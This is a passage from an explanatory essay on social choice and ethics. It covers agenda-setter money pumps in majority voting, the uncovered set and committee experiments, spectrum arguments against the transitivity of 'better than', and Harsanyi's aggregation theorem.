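| Third | $35, $35, $0 | $30, $30, $30 | Alan, Betty |

We can work backward from the third offer, which Alan and Betty would accept. Betty and Chico would therefore accept the second, and so Alan and Chico accept the first. The committee gives up $75 in a single vote, even though everyone understood the whole sequence. Alan and Chico made no mistake, because if either had voted no, Alan would have got nothing and Chico would have got $5.

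So members can rationally vote for something that leaves all of them worse off than before. People who overfish a lake can likewise each act sensibly, given what the others will do, and still ruin it for everyone. Alan and Chico could avoid their loss by promising each other to refuse every offer, which would leave them with $30 each. But the promise would have to be binding, because Alan could make another $5 by breaking it at the third offer.

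A single person can try something similar by making a plan and sticking to it. The philosopher Ned McClennen called this resolute choice, and Rabinowicz agrees that it defeats the pump, though he doesn't think rationality requires it. The academic would need willpower to do this, while a committee would need a contract or a rule that stops a later majority from undoing an earlier one's decision.

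Requiring more than two votes out of three would not help in general. Rabinowicz constructs a cycle of 100 options in which every step is an improvement in 99 respects out of 100. If we replace the respects with voters, each step wins by 99 votes to 1. Only unanimity rules out such cycles, since a series of steps that are all good for everyone cannot leave anyone worse off. But a unanimity rule leaves many pairs of options unranked, and there is a separate money pump argument against such gaps.

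### Decisions about two things at once

Dividing money is an unusually easy way to get a cycle, because any two members can always gain at the third one's expense. Most committees decide on policies instead. If everyone judges these along a single line, the middle member's favourite beats everything else, a result known as Duncan Black's median voter theorem (1948). The theorem fails once there are two things to decide.

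Suppose our committee is setting next year's budgets for roads and parks. Alan wants no change, Betty wants $6,000 more for roads, and Chico wants $6,000 more for parks. We can draw a map with roads on one axis and parks on the other, and assume that each member prefers whichever point is closer to their favourite.

The three favourites are the corners of a triangle. Every budget lies off at least one of the three lines through the triangle's sides. If we move the budget straight towards that line, it gets closer to the two favourites on the line, so those two members will vote for the change. Every budget therefore loses to some other budget. Three members can avoid this only if their favourites lie on a single line.

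The economist Charles Plott worked out the general condition for an unbeaten option in 1967. In a committee of five, for example, an unbeaten option generally exists only if it is one member's favourite and the other four members' favourites form two pairs, with the option on the straight line between the favourites in each pair. Even a tiny change in one member's favourite can break this arrangement. Cohen concludes in *Social Choice*, a set of lecture notes, that an unbeaten option virtually never exists with two dimensions and at least three people.

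The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that this hardly mattered, because the cycles would be confined to a small part of the map. In 1976, Richard McKelvey proved him wrong. When there is no unbeaten option, someone who controls the agenda can lead sincere voters from any point on the map to any other. Here is a route for our committee, with changes to each budget in thousands of dollars:

| Vote | Roads | Parks | In favour |
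|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +2 | +2 | – |
| 1 | +2 | −1.9 | Alan, Betty |
| 2 | −1.9 | −1.9 | Alan, Chico |
| 3 | +7.8 | +7.8 | Betty, Chico |
| 4 | +7.8 | −7.7 | Alan, Betty |
| 5 | −7.7 | −7.7 | Alan, Chico |
| 6 | +13.6 | +13.6 | Betty, Chico |
| 7 | +10 | −3 | all three |

The first six proposals all use the same method. If we reflect the current budget in the line through two members' favourites, the mirror image is as far from each favourite as the current budget is. Both members therefore slightly prefer a proposal that stops just short of the mirror image. Each round of three votes pushes the two budgets almost $6,000 further up, and the agenda setter can repeat this for as many rounds as he likes. Once the budget is far enough from the members' favourites, everyone will vote for the one the agenda setter wanted all along. In this example he wanted $10,000 more for roads and $3,000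 less for parks, which all three members like less than the budget they started with.

Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* points out that the popular name for McKelvey's result, the chaos theorem, is misleading. The theorem describes what one person could do with enough control, and doesn't predict that majorities will wander at random. That person has to know everyone's preferences and be the only one making proposals. The members have to vote on each proposal as if it were the last, accept any improvement however small, and never adjourn or strike a deal. There must also be no limit on how extreme a proposal can be, so a committee that would not consider cutting its parks budget could not follow the route in the table.

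### Where committees end up

In 1980, the political scientist Nicholas Miller used the idea of covering to partly answer how much the agenda can still change the outcome when members look ahead. Option A covers option B if A beats B by majority and no option that loses to B beats A. When no pairwise vote is tied, this means that A beats B and everything that B beats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers.

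Of the four divisions of the $90, equal shares cover ($5, $0, $10). Equal shares beat it unanimously, and they also beat ($0, $40, $5), the only division that ($5, $0, $10) beats, by two votes to one. Nothing covers any of the other three divisions, so those three form the uncovered set.

The division that was bad for everyone was bound to drop out. If everybody prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third option also prefers A to it, so A beats everything that B beats. Miller showed that the uncovered set is never empty, and that it contains only the Condorcet winner when there is one. He also showed that an uncovered option can beat any other option in at most two steps, either directly or by beating a third option that beats the other one. The supporters of an uncovered option can therefore always bring it back with a short agenda, if the rules let them make proposals.

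Miller proved that voters who look ahead end up in the uncovered set under the standard amendment procedure, in which each new proposal faces the winner of the previous vote. In *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (1987), Feld, Grofman and colleagues report research suggesting that most reasonable agendas lead there. The outsider's reversed offers are an exception, because he leaves after the first acceptance and the members never vote between his offer and equal shares. If the rules required a final vote between his offer and the original division, ($5, $0, $10) would lose by three votes to none. Members who looked ahead would then hold out for ($35, $35, $0), and the outsider would make only $20.

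The best-known experiments on this, reported in Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), predate Miller's idea. Five-member committees, made up mostly of students, chose a point on a plane by majority vote. Each point was worth a different amount of money to each member. Members could discuss the proposals and say which they preferred, but could not reveal the amounts. Fiorina and Plott compared the results with the predictions of 16 theories. When there was an unbeaten option, the best prediction was that the committee would choose it. The third series of experiments had no unbeaten option, and none of the theories did well, but the 15 outcomes still lay fairly close together. Fiorina and Plott wondered whether "some unidentified theory is waiting to be discovered and used".

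In *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006) proposed the uncovered set as that theory. The set had been too hard to compute for most arrangements of preferences, so they used a program that checked a grid of points one by one. In the third series, 12 of the 15 committees had chosen a point inside the uncovered set, and another had chosen one very close to it.

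Fifteen committees are not many, and a large enough set will contain most outcomes whatever the members do. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, therefore ran new experiments, for which Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, give the counts:

| Committee | Sessions | Ended inside the uncovered set | Inside or within one grid unit |
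|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, first arrangement | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 members, second arrangement | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the uncovered set took up about 64% of the area in which no outcome is Pareto-dominated. The second row is much better evidence, because the set took up only 18% of that area and still contained 17 of 28 outcomes. The large committees, whose members could talk little or not at all, chose outcomes inside the uncovered set less than half the time. The abstract of the 2008 paper says that outcomes "overwhelmingly lie in or near the uncovered set", but "overwhelmingly" is a strong word for 78 sessions out of 103.

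Every session began at a Pareto-dominated point, one that all the members would have agreed to leave, and 101 of the 103 ended at a point that was not dominated. But these committees had an open agenda. The experimenters chose at random who would make the next proposal, and a majority could vote to adjourn. Nobody had the outsider's power to set the agenda, so the experiments show how majority rule works without an agenda setter, not how well a committee would resist one.

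Procedure mattered even in the 1978 committees. In 17 of the 40 experiments in the first series, a proposal beat at least five others but did not become the committee's decision. Fiorina and Plott note that ending each meeting after a proposal's fifth win, as an earlier study had done, would have changed those 17 outcomes, assuming the members had behaved the same way.

Moral concerns, as well as strategy, may have held these groups together. *Transcript of a Five-Member Committee Experiment* (Plott, 2014) describes the law students in a similar committee as both skilled in strategy and sensitive to moral concerns. Fiorina and Plott found that members often wrongly assumed that everyone's payments were the same. Those who gave way to pleas from people further from the centre could end up earning less than the people they had helped. A committee with such concerns might refuse the first proposal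 about the $90 because it leaves Chico with nothing.

There is also some evidence that good outcomes don't last. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), committees made repeated decisions with the same preferences, using two of the arrangements from 1978. Their decisions moved away from the unbeaten option during the experiment, and whether such an option existed made no noticeable difference to their behaviour.

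### Whose mistake is it?

When the academic pays the dean to keep her own contract, we can tell her to sort out her preferences. Gustafsson uses this point to answer the objection that she never really had the option of keeping A for free, because she couldn't trust herself to refuse the later offers. He replies that her own cyclic preferences put that option out of her reach.

Nobody on the committee is in the academic's position. Alan, Betty and Chico would each have to stop preferring more money to less. The committee can't keep its equal shares because a different pair gains from each change, and no member's preferences contain a cycle. To call the group irrational in the same sense as the academic, we would have to treat it as a single agent, which James Buchanan refused to do.

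Rabinowicz doubts that exploitation settles whether preferences are rational, even for a single person. He thinks we should judge preferences by the reasons for them as well as by their consequences, and he compares them with beliefs. Someone who expects to be brainwashed has good reason not to trust their future opinions, yet a bookmaker could use this distrust to sell them a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Similarly, Alan has good reason not to trust the committee's future majorities, and the outsider makes money from his distrust.

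But Buchanan's objection doesn't change the fact that the three members started with $90 and ended with $15, which is bad for them whether or not the group has a mind. The example shows that taking a series of majority votes can be dangerous when one person controls the agenda, and that is a good reason to change the procedure. How urgent the change is depends on how likely the committee is to meet such a person. Gustafsson could ignore that likelihood because he was asking only whether a set of preferences is rational.

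The members also don't need to get rid of the cycle. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if a reasonable choice is still possible when all the options are available at once, and he gives Condorcet's paradox as an example. If the committee chose once from the full list of divisions and ruled out every division that another covers, it could not end up with ($5, $0, $10). A proposed AI referee for groups with cyclic majorities also relies on covering. But the committee's choice has to be final. Gustafsson shows that a person who applies covering again at each step can still lose money, because the option that covered the bad outcome may no longer be available.

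Ranking the four divisions by total money would also protect the committee. The totals are $90, $70, $45 and $15, so the committee would refuse every offer. But any consistent ranking, even one as arbitrary as the friends' standing rule about snacks, keeps a group from paying to end up where it started. The money pump is therefore no reason to choose summed utilities over other consistent rankings.

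## From one person's agony to many people's headaches: whether "better than" itself can cycle

In Ward 2 and on the committee, the cycles came from combining several people's preferences, so James Buchanan could reply that nobody held the cyclic view. That reply doesn't work against the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, who have argued that cycles can also arise when one person, thinking as carefully as possible, judges which outcomes are better. If they are right, "better than" might itself be cyclic, and we couldn't call a group irrational just because its preferences are.

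### The spectrum argument

Rachels devised the first argument of this kind in an undergraduate thesis at Oxford in 1993. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives a version with a single sufferer that starts with one year of excruciating agony. Each step makes the pain slightly less intense and doubles its duration. After 25 steps the pain is no worse than a hangnail, but it lasts for more than 33 million years. Each step seems to make things worse, yet the long hangnail pain seems better than the year of agony. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes Rachels' own example, which multiplies the duration by 100 at each step and ends at 10<sup>50</sup> years.

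It is hard to have a view about lives that long. But Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, notes that similar arguments work with many people living at the same time. If we double the number of sufferers 32 times, we get from one person to about 4.3 billion, roughly half the people alive. Suppose that everyone's pain lasts a year, and that we can rate its severity from 0 to 100 on a scale that means the same for everybody:

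| | People | Severity | People × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agony | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 step | 2 | 97 | 194 |
| After 2 steps | 4 | 94 | 376 |
| Migraines (16 steps) | 65,536 | 52 | 3.4 million |
| After 31 steps | 2.1 billion | 7 | 15.0 billion |
| Faint headaches (32 steps) | 4.3 billion | 4 | 17.2 billion |

Temkin has put the one-person version to thousands of people at lectures. He first asks whether they would rather have a certain pain, or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. By his estimate, over 95% choose the shorter, more intense pain. He then describes two very long lives. One has 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, which the person later forgets. The other has 16 bites a month and no torture. Again, over 95% prefer the life with the extra bite, however long the lives last. These are estimates from lectures, not survey results,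 but most readers will probably agree with the majority both times.

Applied to many people, the argument has three premises:

1. If a pain is only slightly milder but many more people suffer it, the outcome is worse.
2. A pain that devastates one person's life is worse than any number of pains that hardly affect anyone's.
3. "Better than" is transitive.

By the first premise, the agony is better than the outcome after one step, which is better than the outcome after two steps, and so on. By transitivity, the agony is then better than the headaches. The second premise implies the opposite. So if we can get from agony to a faint headache in small steps, the two premises and transitivity can't all be true.

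Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails. He now thinks only that we must reject one of the premises, and he can't decide which. Rejecting transitivity would cause problems, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory assumes it and many ordinary decisions rely on it. Someone choosing between seven cars might compare two, drop the loser, compare the winner with the next, and so on. This takes only six comparisons, but if "better than" can cycle, the result may depend on the order of the comparisons, as it did for the candidates in Ward 2.

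### Do the values change, or only the way they combine?

Temkin explains this by proposing that different things matter in different comparisons. When we compare the agony with the outcome after one step, we multiply the severity of the pain by the number of people who suffer it. When we compare the agony with the headaches, we instead consider how the pain affects a person's life. Rachels (1998) similarly holds that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind.

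Temkin calls this the Essentially Comparative View, because how good an outcome is depends on what we compare it with. He contrasts it with the Internal Aspects View, on which each outcome has a fixed value that depends only on its own features. If these values are single numbers, "better than" has to be transitive, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

Muñoz points out that a fixed value doesn't have to be a single number. It could be a list of numbers, one for each way in which a thing can be good. He imagines someone judging three philosophers on their depth, elegance and funniness:

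| | Depth | Elegance | Funniness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are the same numbers as in the example of the friends' snacks, with qualities in place of people. If we add them up, Dina comes first. But suppose one philosopher is better than another if she is better in most respects. Then Dina is better than Ellie (deeper and funnier), Ellie is better than Fumi (deeper and more elegant), and Fumi is better than Dina (more elegant and funnier). The scores are the same in every comparison, so the cycle comes entirely from the rule for combining them.

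Real choices can look like this. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward describes Johanna Thoma's example of three flats. The smallest has a garden view and a 5-minute commute, the middle one has a beautiful view and a 60-minute commute, and the largest has a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute. The middle flat beats the smallest on size and view, the largest beats the middle one on size and commute, and the smallest beats the largest on view and commute.

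Muñoz doesn't recommend judging outcomes by majority rule, but other rules also produce cycles. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, invents the word "ertnog" to describe one. If two things differ in height by two inches or more, the taller is more ertnog. Otherwise, the heavier is. Take three people:

| | Height | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 inches | 200 lb |
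| B | 71 inches | 180 lb |
| C | 72 inches | 160 lb |

A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because the two people in each pair are close in height and the first is heavier. But C is more ertnog than A, because C is two inches taller. So the relation cycles, even though each person's height and weight are the same in every comparison.

Muñoz uses a rule like this to explain a spectrum argument about populations, and we can adapt it to pains. If two outcomes differ in severity by less than 60 points, the one with less total pain is better. If they differ by 60 points or more, the one with the milder pain is better. The agony is then better than the migraines, and the migraines are better than the headaches, because each pair differs in severity by only 48 points and the better outcome involves less total pain. But the headaches are better than the agony, because they are milder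 by 96 points.

The rule reproduces the cycle in three steps, but it has a weakness. Many people who think that no number of faint headaches is as bad as one person's agony will also think that no number is as bad as 65,536 people having year-long migraines. We could lower the cut-off to fit their view, but any sharp cut-off will put some pair on what looks like the wrong side. Muñoz calls his own rules simplistic.

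Ingmar Persson combined fixed values with cycles before Muñoz did. In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) objected that this combination gives up many of the features of practical reasoning that attract people to fixed values. Muñoz admits that his account and Temkin's may be two descriptions of the same view, since they can agree about which outcomes are better than which. He prefers his own because the total amount of pain remains a real feature of an outcome even when it doesn't decide the comparison.

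### Can a rational person have such preferences?

Temkin once had to choose between no fireplace, a basic one for $800 and a better one for $1,100. As Muñoz tells it, the basic fireplace seemed worth $800 and the improvement another $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace.

Baumann argues that intransitive preferences can be rational because the importance of a difference need not grow in proportion to its size. To illustrate with Temkin's choice, suppose the basic fireplace adds 8 points of comfort and the improvement adds 3, while spending $800 takes away 7 points and spending $300 takes away 2. Both steps are then worth taking. If the losses add up, spending $1,100 takes away 9 points, so the better fireplace is worth buying outright. But if a single $1,100 bill takes away 14 points, more than the two smaller bills together, then having no fireplace is better than having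 the improved one, and the preferences form a cycle.

It isn't obvious that Temkin should treat the money this way. Someone who buys the basic fireplace and then upgrades has still spent $1,100. Baumann accepts that intransitive preferences can make choices hard, but denies that they lead to scepticism about rational choice.

In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) thinks the whole dispute is confused, because no single true theory of rationality exists to settle whether transitivity is required. On this view, whether to assume transitivity depends on the model's purpose. This is sensible advice for an economist modelling shoppers or a biologist modelling foraging animals, but it doesn't help someone who can prevent either the agony or the headaches and wants to know which is worse.

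### What "better" means

John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", as it is part of the meaning of "taller". If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, we know without measuring that Ann is taller than Carl. On this view, someone who says that "better than" cycles has misunderstood the word, and no example about headaches could show that it does cycle.

Temkin replies that people can define "better" so that it must be transitive, but that this won't settle what we have most reason to choose. In his sense, A is better than B if, given everything relevant to comparing the two, there is most reason from an impartial point of view to rank A as more desirable. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what value is like, not on how we define the word.

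Michael Huemer agrees with Broome. He thinks "better" means "having a higher degree of goodness", and that a thing's degree of goodness doesn't depend on what it is compared with. Together these claims imply transitivity, but Temkin would reject the second, and Muñoz would deny that degrees of goodness have to fall on a single scale. Huemer's other arguments are harder to avoid.

One of them combines outcomes into packages. Suppose four pains form a cycle in which the second is worse than the first, the third is worse than the second, the fourth is worse than the third, and the first is worse than the fourth. Now compare having the first and third with having the second and fourth:

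- The second is worse than the first and the fourth is worse than the third, so the package of second and fourth is worse.
- The third is worse than the second and the first is worse than the fourth, so the package of first and third is worse.

The two packages can't each be worse than the other. The argument assumes that replacing every part of a package with something worse makes the whole package worse. Temkin might deny this by arguing that what matters can change when we compare packages instead of single pains. But he would then have to give up this principle as well as transitivity, and it seems almost as obvious.

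Nebel's argument doesn't require packages or assume transitivity. He takes the one-person spectrum and adds the same amount of ecstasy to every outcome, say three years, choosing the amount so that the life with a year of agony is neither good nor bad overall. Each step makes the pain slightly milder and doubles its length, as before. After three steps, the life contains eight years of terrible pain and is clearly bad. Nebel then applies the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. Every later life is worse than the one before it, so every later life is bad, including the last. But according to Rachels and Temkin, the agony is worse than the last pain, so the life with the agony must be bad too, which contradicts the stipulation that it is neither good nor bad.

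To keep the cycle, someone would have to say that a life can be worse than a bad life without being bad, or that nothing is ever good or bad. Nebel finds both unbelievable. His principle seems to hold for any adjective that comes in degrees: if Sally is tall for her age and a classmate of the same age is taller, the classmate is tall for that age too. This is a strong argument against the spectrum cycles because it uses only ordinary judgments about what is bad, but we can't tell from it which of the original judgments is mistaken.

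### Which judgment is mistaken?

Huemer blames the judgment about the headaches. He thinks that we often judge how bad something is by how much aversion we feel when we imagine it, and that this aversion can't grow in proportion when the numbers are large. Even if a billion headaches are a thousand times as bad as a million, nobody feels a thousand times as much aversion to them. We would therefore underrate the headaches however bad they really were.

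In the many-person version, someone might prefer the headaches without trying to imagine 4.3 billion of them, because no single headache sufferer has a complaint nearly as serious as the person in agony has. This reasoning doesn't work when one person suffers everything, since the same person has both the agony and the millions of years of hangnails to complain about. Doubts about large numbers therefore damage Rachels' original example more than the many-person version.

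Nebel tentatively blames one of the small steps instead. He compares the argument to the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, although removing enough grains must. Somewhere between agony and a faint headache there may be a step that doesn't make things worse, but we can't say where because "serious pain" is vague. Muñoz points out in reply that a cycle doesn't require vagueness, since his own rule produces one with a sharp cut-off. Vagueness could still play a part in the judgments people actually make.

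Whether or not the step is vague, it would have to be strange, because at some point a three-point drop in severity would make up for doubling the number of victims. If we multiplied the number by a million each time instead, the same drop would at some point make up for that too.

Handfield suggests a less drastic way out: leaving some outcomes unranked. These must include neighbouring outcomes in the sequence. If every small step makes things worse, transitivity still ranks the agony above the headaches, so leaving only those two unranked wouldn't help. Handfield prefers gaps to cycles because many philosophers already accept that some values can't be compared. He also thinks that someone with gaps in their ranking can avoid being money-pumped by following a simple policy, such as keeping what they have whenever two options are unranked.

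### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn described a related puzzle in 1990. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's version (*Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, 2005), Alice wears a machine that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week she can turn it up one notch and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so she always seems to have a good reason to turn the dial. But at the top, she has $10 million and is in so much pain that she would give it all back to return to zero.

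Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that the story is inconsistent, because if every setting felt exactly like the one before, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0. They follow Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who in 1997 described each setting by how likely it is to produce each level of pain. At setting 10, for example, Alice might feel no discomfort 82% of the time and slight discomfort 18% of the time. At setting 11, the figures might be 81% and 19%. She could easily miss the difference in a single trial, but setting 11 is still worse for her.

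The puzzle returns if Alice admits that each turn makes her pain slightly worse but thinks $10,000 more than makes up for it. Voorhoeve and Binmore think she is using a mental shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky studied in experiments. When two options are similar in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by the others. Alice ignores a small increase in pain at each of a thousand turns, but the total increase is too large to ignore. When Tversky told his subjects that their choices had been intransitive, they typically agreed that they had made a mistake somewhere.

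To correct it, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that Alice compare each setting with zero and put a price on the difference. She might value a move from zero to setting 11, which pays $110,000, at $60,000, but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, which pays $7.49 million. Ranking options by price always gives a transitive order, so the exercise can't by itself show that her values were transitive all along. Voorhoeve and Binmore partly answer this objection by having her repeat the exercise from other starting points and revise any inconsistent prices.

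Their diagnosis fits Alice better than it fits the table of pains. Someone can say that two people at severity 97 are worse than one at 100 without ignoring the three-point difference, because total severity still nearly doubles.

### Small claims against a life

Many people want the number of people affected to count, but only up to a point. They would save a thousand people from losing a leg rather than save one life, yet they would not let someone die to prevent headaches, however many people would have them. Philosophers call this limited aggregation. On a natural version of the view, a smaller claim counts against a larger one only if the two are close enough in strength. Public health planners face the same issue when they have to compare tooth caps with surgery.

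The rule with the 60-point cut-off is a rule of this kind, so limited aggregation can certainly produce cycles. But it doesn't have to. Here are some ways to avoid them:

- **Draw a fixed line.** Suppose every pain of 50 or above is serious, and we compare totals of serious pain first, using minor pain only to break ties. This gives a transitive ranking, with the headaches best, the agony next and the migraines worst. But one person at severity 52 now outweighs everyone on Earth at 49.
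- **Cap the total.** Suppose faint headaches can never add up to more than 50 points, however many there are. The agony, at 100, is always worse. Huemer objects to caps of this sort because they make the importance of your headache depend on how many people have had headaches before you, including the ancient Egyptians.
- **Look at the whole list first.** Suppose a claim counts only if it is close enough to the strongest claim anyone has. If we can relieve only one of the three groups, the migraines count against the agony but the headaches don't, so we relieve the migraines. But if the person in agony recovers, the headaches count again and outweigh the migraines.

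The last way out resembles what happened in Ward 2, where Gordon's presence could change who won between the other two. Handfield thinks this kind of dependence is much less damaging than a cycle within a fixed list of options, because without a cycle at least one option is always no worse than any other. This way out also comes closest of the three to how people seem to think about such cases.

Limited aggregation has a further problem even without a cycle. In a case Huemer discusses, we must either let one of 1,010 people suffer for 1,000 days or give all 1,010 a single day of pain. Spreading the pain seems better. But suppose we face the same choice 1,000 times, with a different person at risk each time. If we always spread the pain, all 1,010 people suffer for 1,000 days. If we never do, only 1,000 people suffer for 1,000 days, and the other ten don't suffer at all. The result of always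 spreading is Pareto-dominated, like the committee's final division of the $90. The solution is similar too: we can choose a policy for all the cases together instead of deciding them one at a time.

### From one judge to many voters

Most of these arguments for transitivity don't apply to majority preferences. Broome's, for example, is about adjectives that come in degrees. "More voters preferred Arab to Gordon" is about how many people ranked one above the other, and it doesn't imply that Arab had more of some quality that every candidate has to some degree.

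Nebel's principle fails for majorities, and nobody finds this puzzling. Suppose the three friends already have apples, and we call a snack "good" if a majority would rather have it than apples. Cherries are good by this test, and a majority prefers bananas to cherries, but bananas aren't good because a majority prefers apples to bananas.

Huemer's assumption about packages fails too. Each of the outsider's three proposals to the committee won a majority, but all three members would have rejected them as a package.

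We also can't explain a majority cycle by saying that someone misjudged a large number or ignored a small difference, since Alan, Betty and Chico may all be right about which snacks they prefer. Muñoz's explanation still applies, because each voter is like one dimension of value, with a fixed ranking and the same weight in every comparison. But what matters to the friends doesn't change between votes, so Temkin's explanation doesn't apply.

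The arguments for transitivity do apply to anyone who claims that the winner of a vote is the better outcome, but Amartya Sen distinguishes judging what is better for society from counting votes. The two can also differ when the votes don't cycle. Suppose the agony, the migraines and the headaches would fall on different people, who vote on each pair of outcomes and care only about their own pain. The agony beats the migraines by 65,536 votes to 1, the migraines beat the headaches by 4.3 billion to 65,536, and the agony beats the headaches by 4.3 billion to 1. Under this ranking, which is the same as the one we get by adding up the pain, one person suffers a year of agony so that nobody else has a headache.

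## One treatment and two patients: the argument for summed utilities

Many people would rather give up adding utilities than let one person suffer agony to spare everyone else a headache. The best-known argument for adding them is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proved that a planner who handles risk consistently, and who has no preference between two options when the people affected have none, must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of those people's utilities.

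Suppose a hospital has one dose of a new drug and two patients who need it, Dev and Emil. Half a dose does nothing. The hospital's planner can give the dose to Dev, to Emil or to neither, or toss a coin to decide who gets it. She also has plenty of an older medicine, which would help both patients but less than the new drug. Each patient cares only about his own treatment.

As with Alan's snacks, we can use gambles to find each patient's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with going untreated at 0 and the new drug at 1. Dev is indifferent between the older medicine and a 70% chance of the new drug, so the older medicine counts as 0.7 for him. Emil is indifferent at 40%:

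| | Dev | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| New drug for Dev | 1 | 0 |
| New drug for Emil | 0 | 1 |
| Older medicine for both | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Neither treated | 0 | 0 |

Each column has its own unit, so the table doesn't tell us whether the new drug would do more for Dev or for Emil.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. Each patient ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The planner also ranks gambles by expected utility, using numbers of her own.
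3. If both patients are indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

The planner's utility for any outcome is therefore a fixed weight times Dev's utility, plus a fixed weight times Emil's, plus a constant that doesn't affect her choices.

To see why, suppose Dev's expected utility is the same under two gambles, and so is Emil's. Both patients are indifferent between the gambles, so the planner is too. Her valuation of a gamble therefore depends only on Dev's expected utility and Emil's. If a fair coin decides which of two different gambles to play, each patient's expected utility is halfway between what the two gambles give him. The planner also ranks gambles by expected utility, so her valuation is halfway between as well. With a biased coin, all three valuations shift in the same proportion. If we plot the planner's valuation as a height above a map of the two patients' utilities,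 these straight-line changes make the surface flat, which means her valuation is a weighted sum of their utilities.

In the hospital, let the planner's utilities be 0 for treating neither patient, *a* for giving Dev the new drug and *b* for giving it to Emil. Then *a* and *b* determine her utility for the older medicine. A coin toss between the older medicine and no treatment gives Dev an expected utility of 0.35 and Emil 0.2. They get the same expected utilities from a lottery that gives the new drug to Dev with probability 0.35, to Emil with probability 0.2 and otherwise to nobody. Both patients are indifferent between the toss and the lottery, so the planner must be too. Half her utility for the older medicine is therefore 0.35*a* + 0.2*b*, so her full utility for it is 0.7*a* + 0.4*b*.

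We can find *a* and *b* from her choices. Suppose she is indifferent between treating Dev for certain and a gamble that treats Emil with probability 0.75 and otherwise treats nobody. Then *a* is three quarters of *b*, and we can set the weights at 3 for Dev and 4 for Emil. The older medicine gets 0.7 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.7, which is less than 4, so she gives Emil the new drug. The theorem also implies that she is indifferent between giving both patients the older medicine and a 92.5% chance of treating Emil, since 3.7 is 92.5% of 4. If she names a different figure, she has violated one of the premises.

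The three premises don't require the weights to be positive. A planner who gave Dev a weight of −3 because she disliked him would satisfy all three. We can exclude her by adding the premise that a planner must prefer whatever is better for one patient and no worse for the other.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

A ranking by sums can't cycle, but Harsanyi's theorem gives us no reason to avoid cycles. Its second premise is that the planner ranks gambles by expected utility, which requires a weak order, so the premise already assumes that her preferences are transitive. The theorem shows what else a planner is committed to if her preferences don't cycle.

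It also doesn't by itself escape Arrow's theorem. Arrow asked for a method that works whatever preferences people have, while Harsanyi's proof takes one set of preferences as given. If two new patients arrive tomorrow, the planner can't infer their weights from her choices about Dev and Emil.

With a common scale, the planner can rank treatments by adding up the utilities of any group of patients, and the ranking is always a weak order. This method follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator. The ranking of two treatments depends only on how much each is worth to each patient, which is Arrow's independence condition restated for utilities. Arrow's theorem does not rule out the method, because it uses the strength of preferences as well as their order, which violates his original condition. The planner has to get information about the strength of preferences from somewhere other than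 Harsanyi's proof.

### Three scales and three decisions

One way to get a common scale is to include death and full health among the prizes. Suppose that Dev, if untreated, would be indifferent between his condition and a gamble with a 20% chance of full health and an 80% chance of death. With the new drug, he would be indifferent if the chance of full health were 50%. For Emil, that chance is 60% if untreated, and the drug would cure him completely. On a scale from death at 0 to full health at 1, the drug therefore adds 0.3 for Dev and 0.4 for Emil.

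That is only one possible scale. The planner might instead put the top of each patient's scale at the best health he can still reach. For Dev, that is his condition after the new drug, so his gain becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Or she might use the original table, which runs from each patient's worst available option to his best. Here are the total gains over treating neither patient:

| Scale for each patient | New drug for Dev | New drug for Emil | Older medicine for both |
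|---|---|---|---|
| Death to full health | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.37 |
| Death to the best health he can reach | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Worst available option to best | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.10** |

Each scale leads to a different decision, although neither patient's preferences have changed, even about gambles. There is a case for all three. Measuring everyone against full health gives the same state of health the same value whoever is in it. But it counts Dev's treatment for less because the drug can't cure him completely, which may seem unfair to him. Measuring from death to his own best avoids this. Measuring from each patient's worst option to their best gives both an equal say, and *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes a theorem by Florian Brandl (2021) that supports a sum of this kind.

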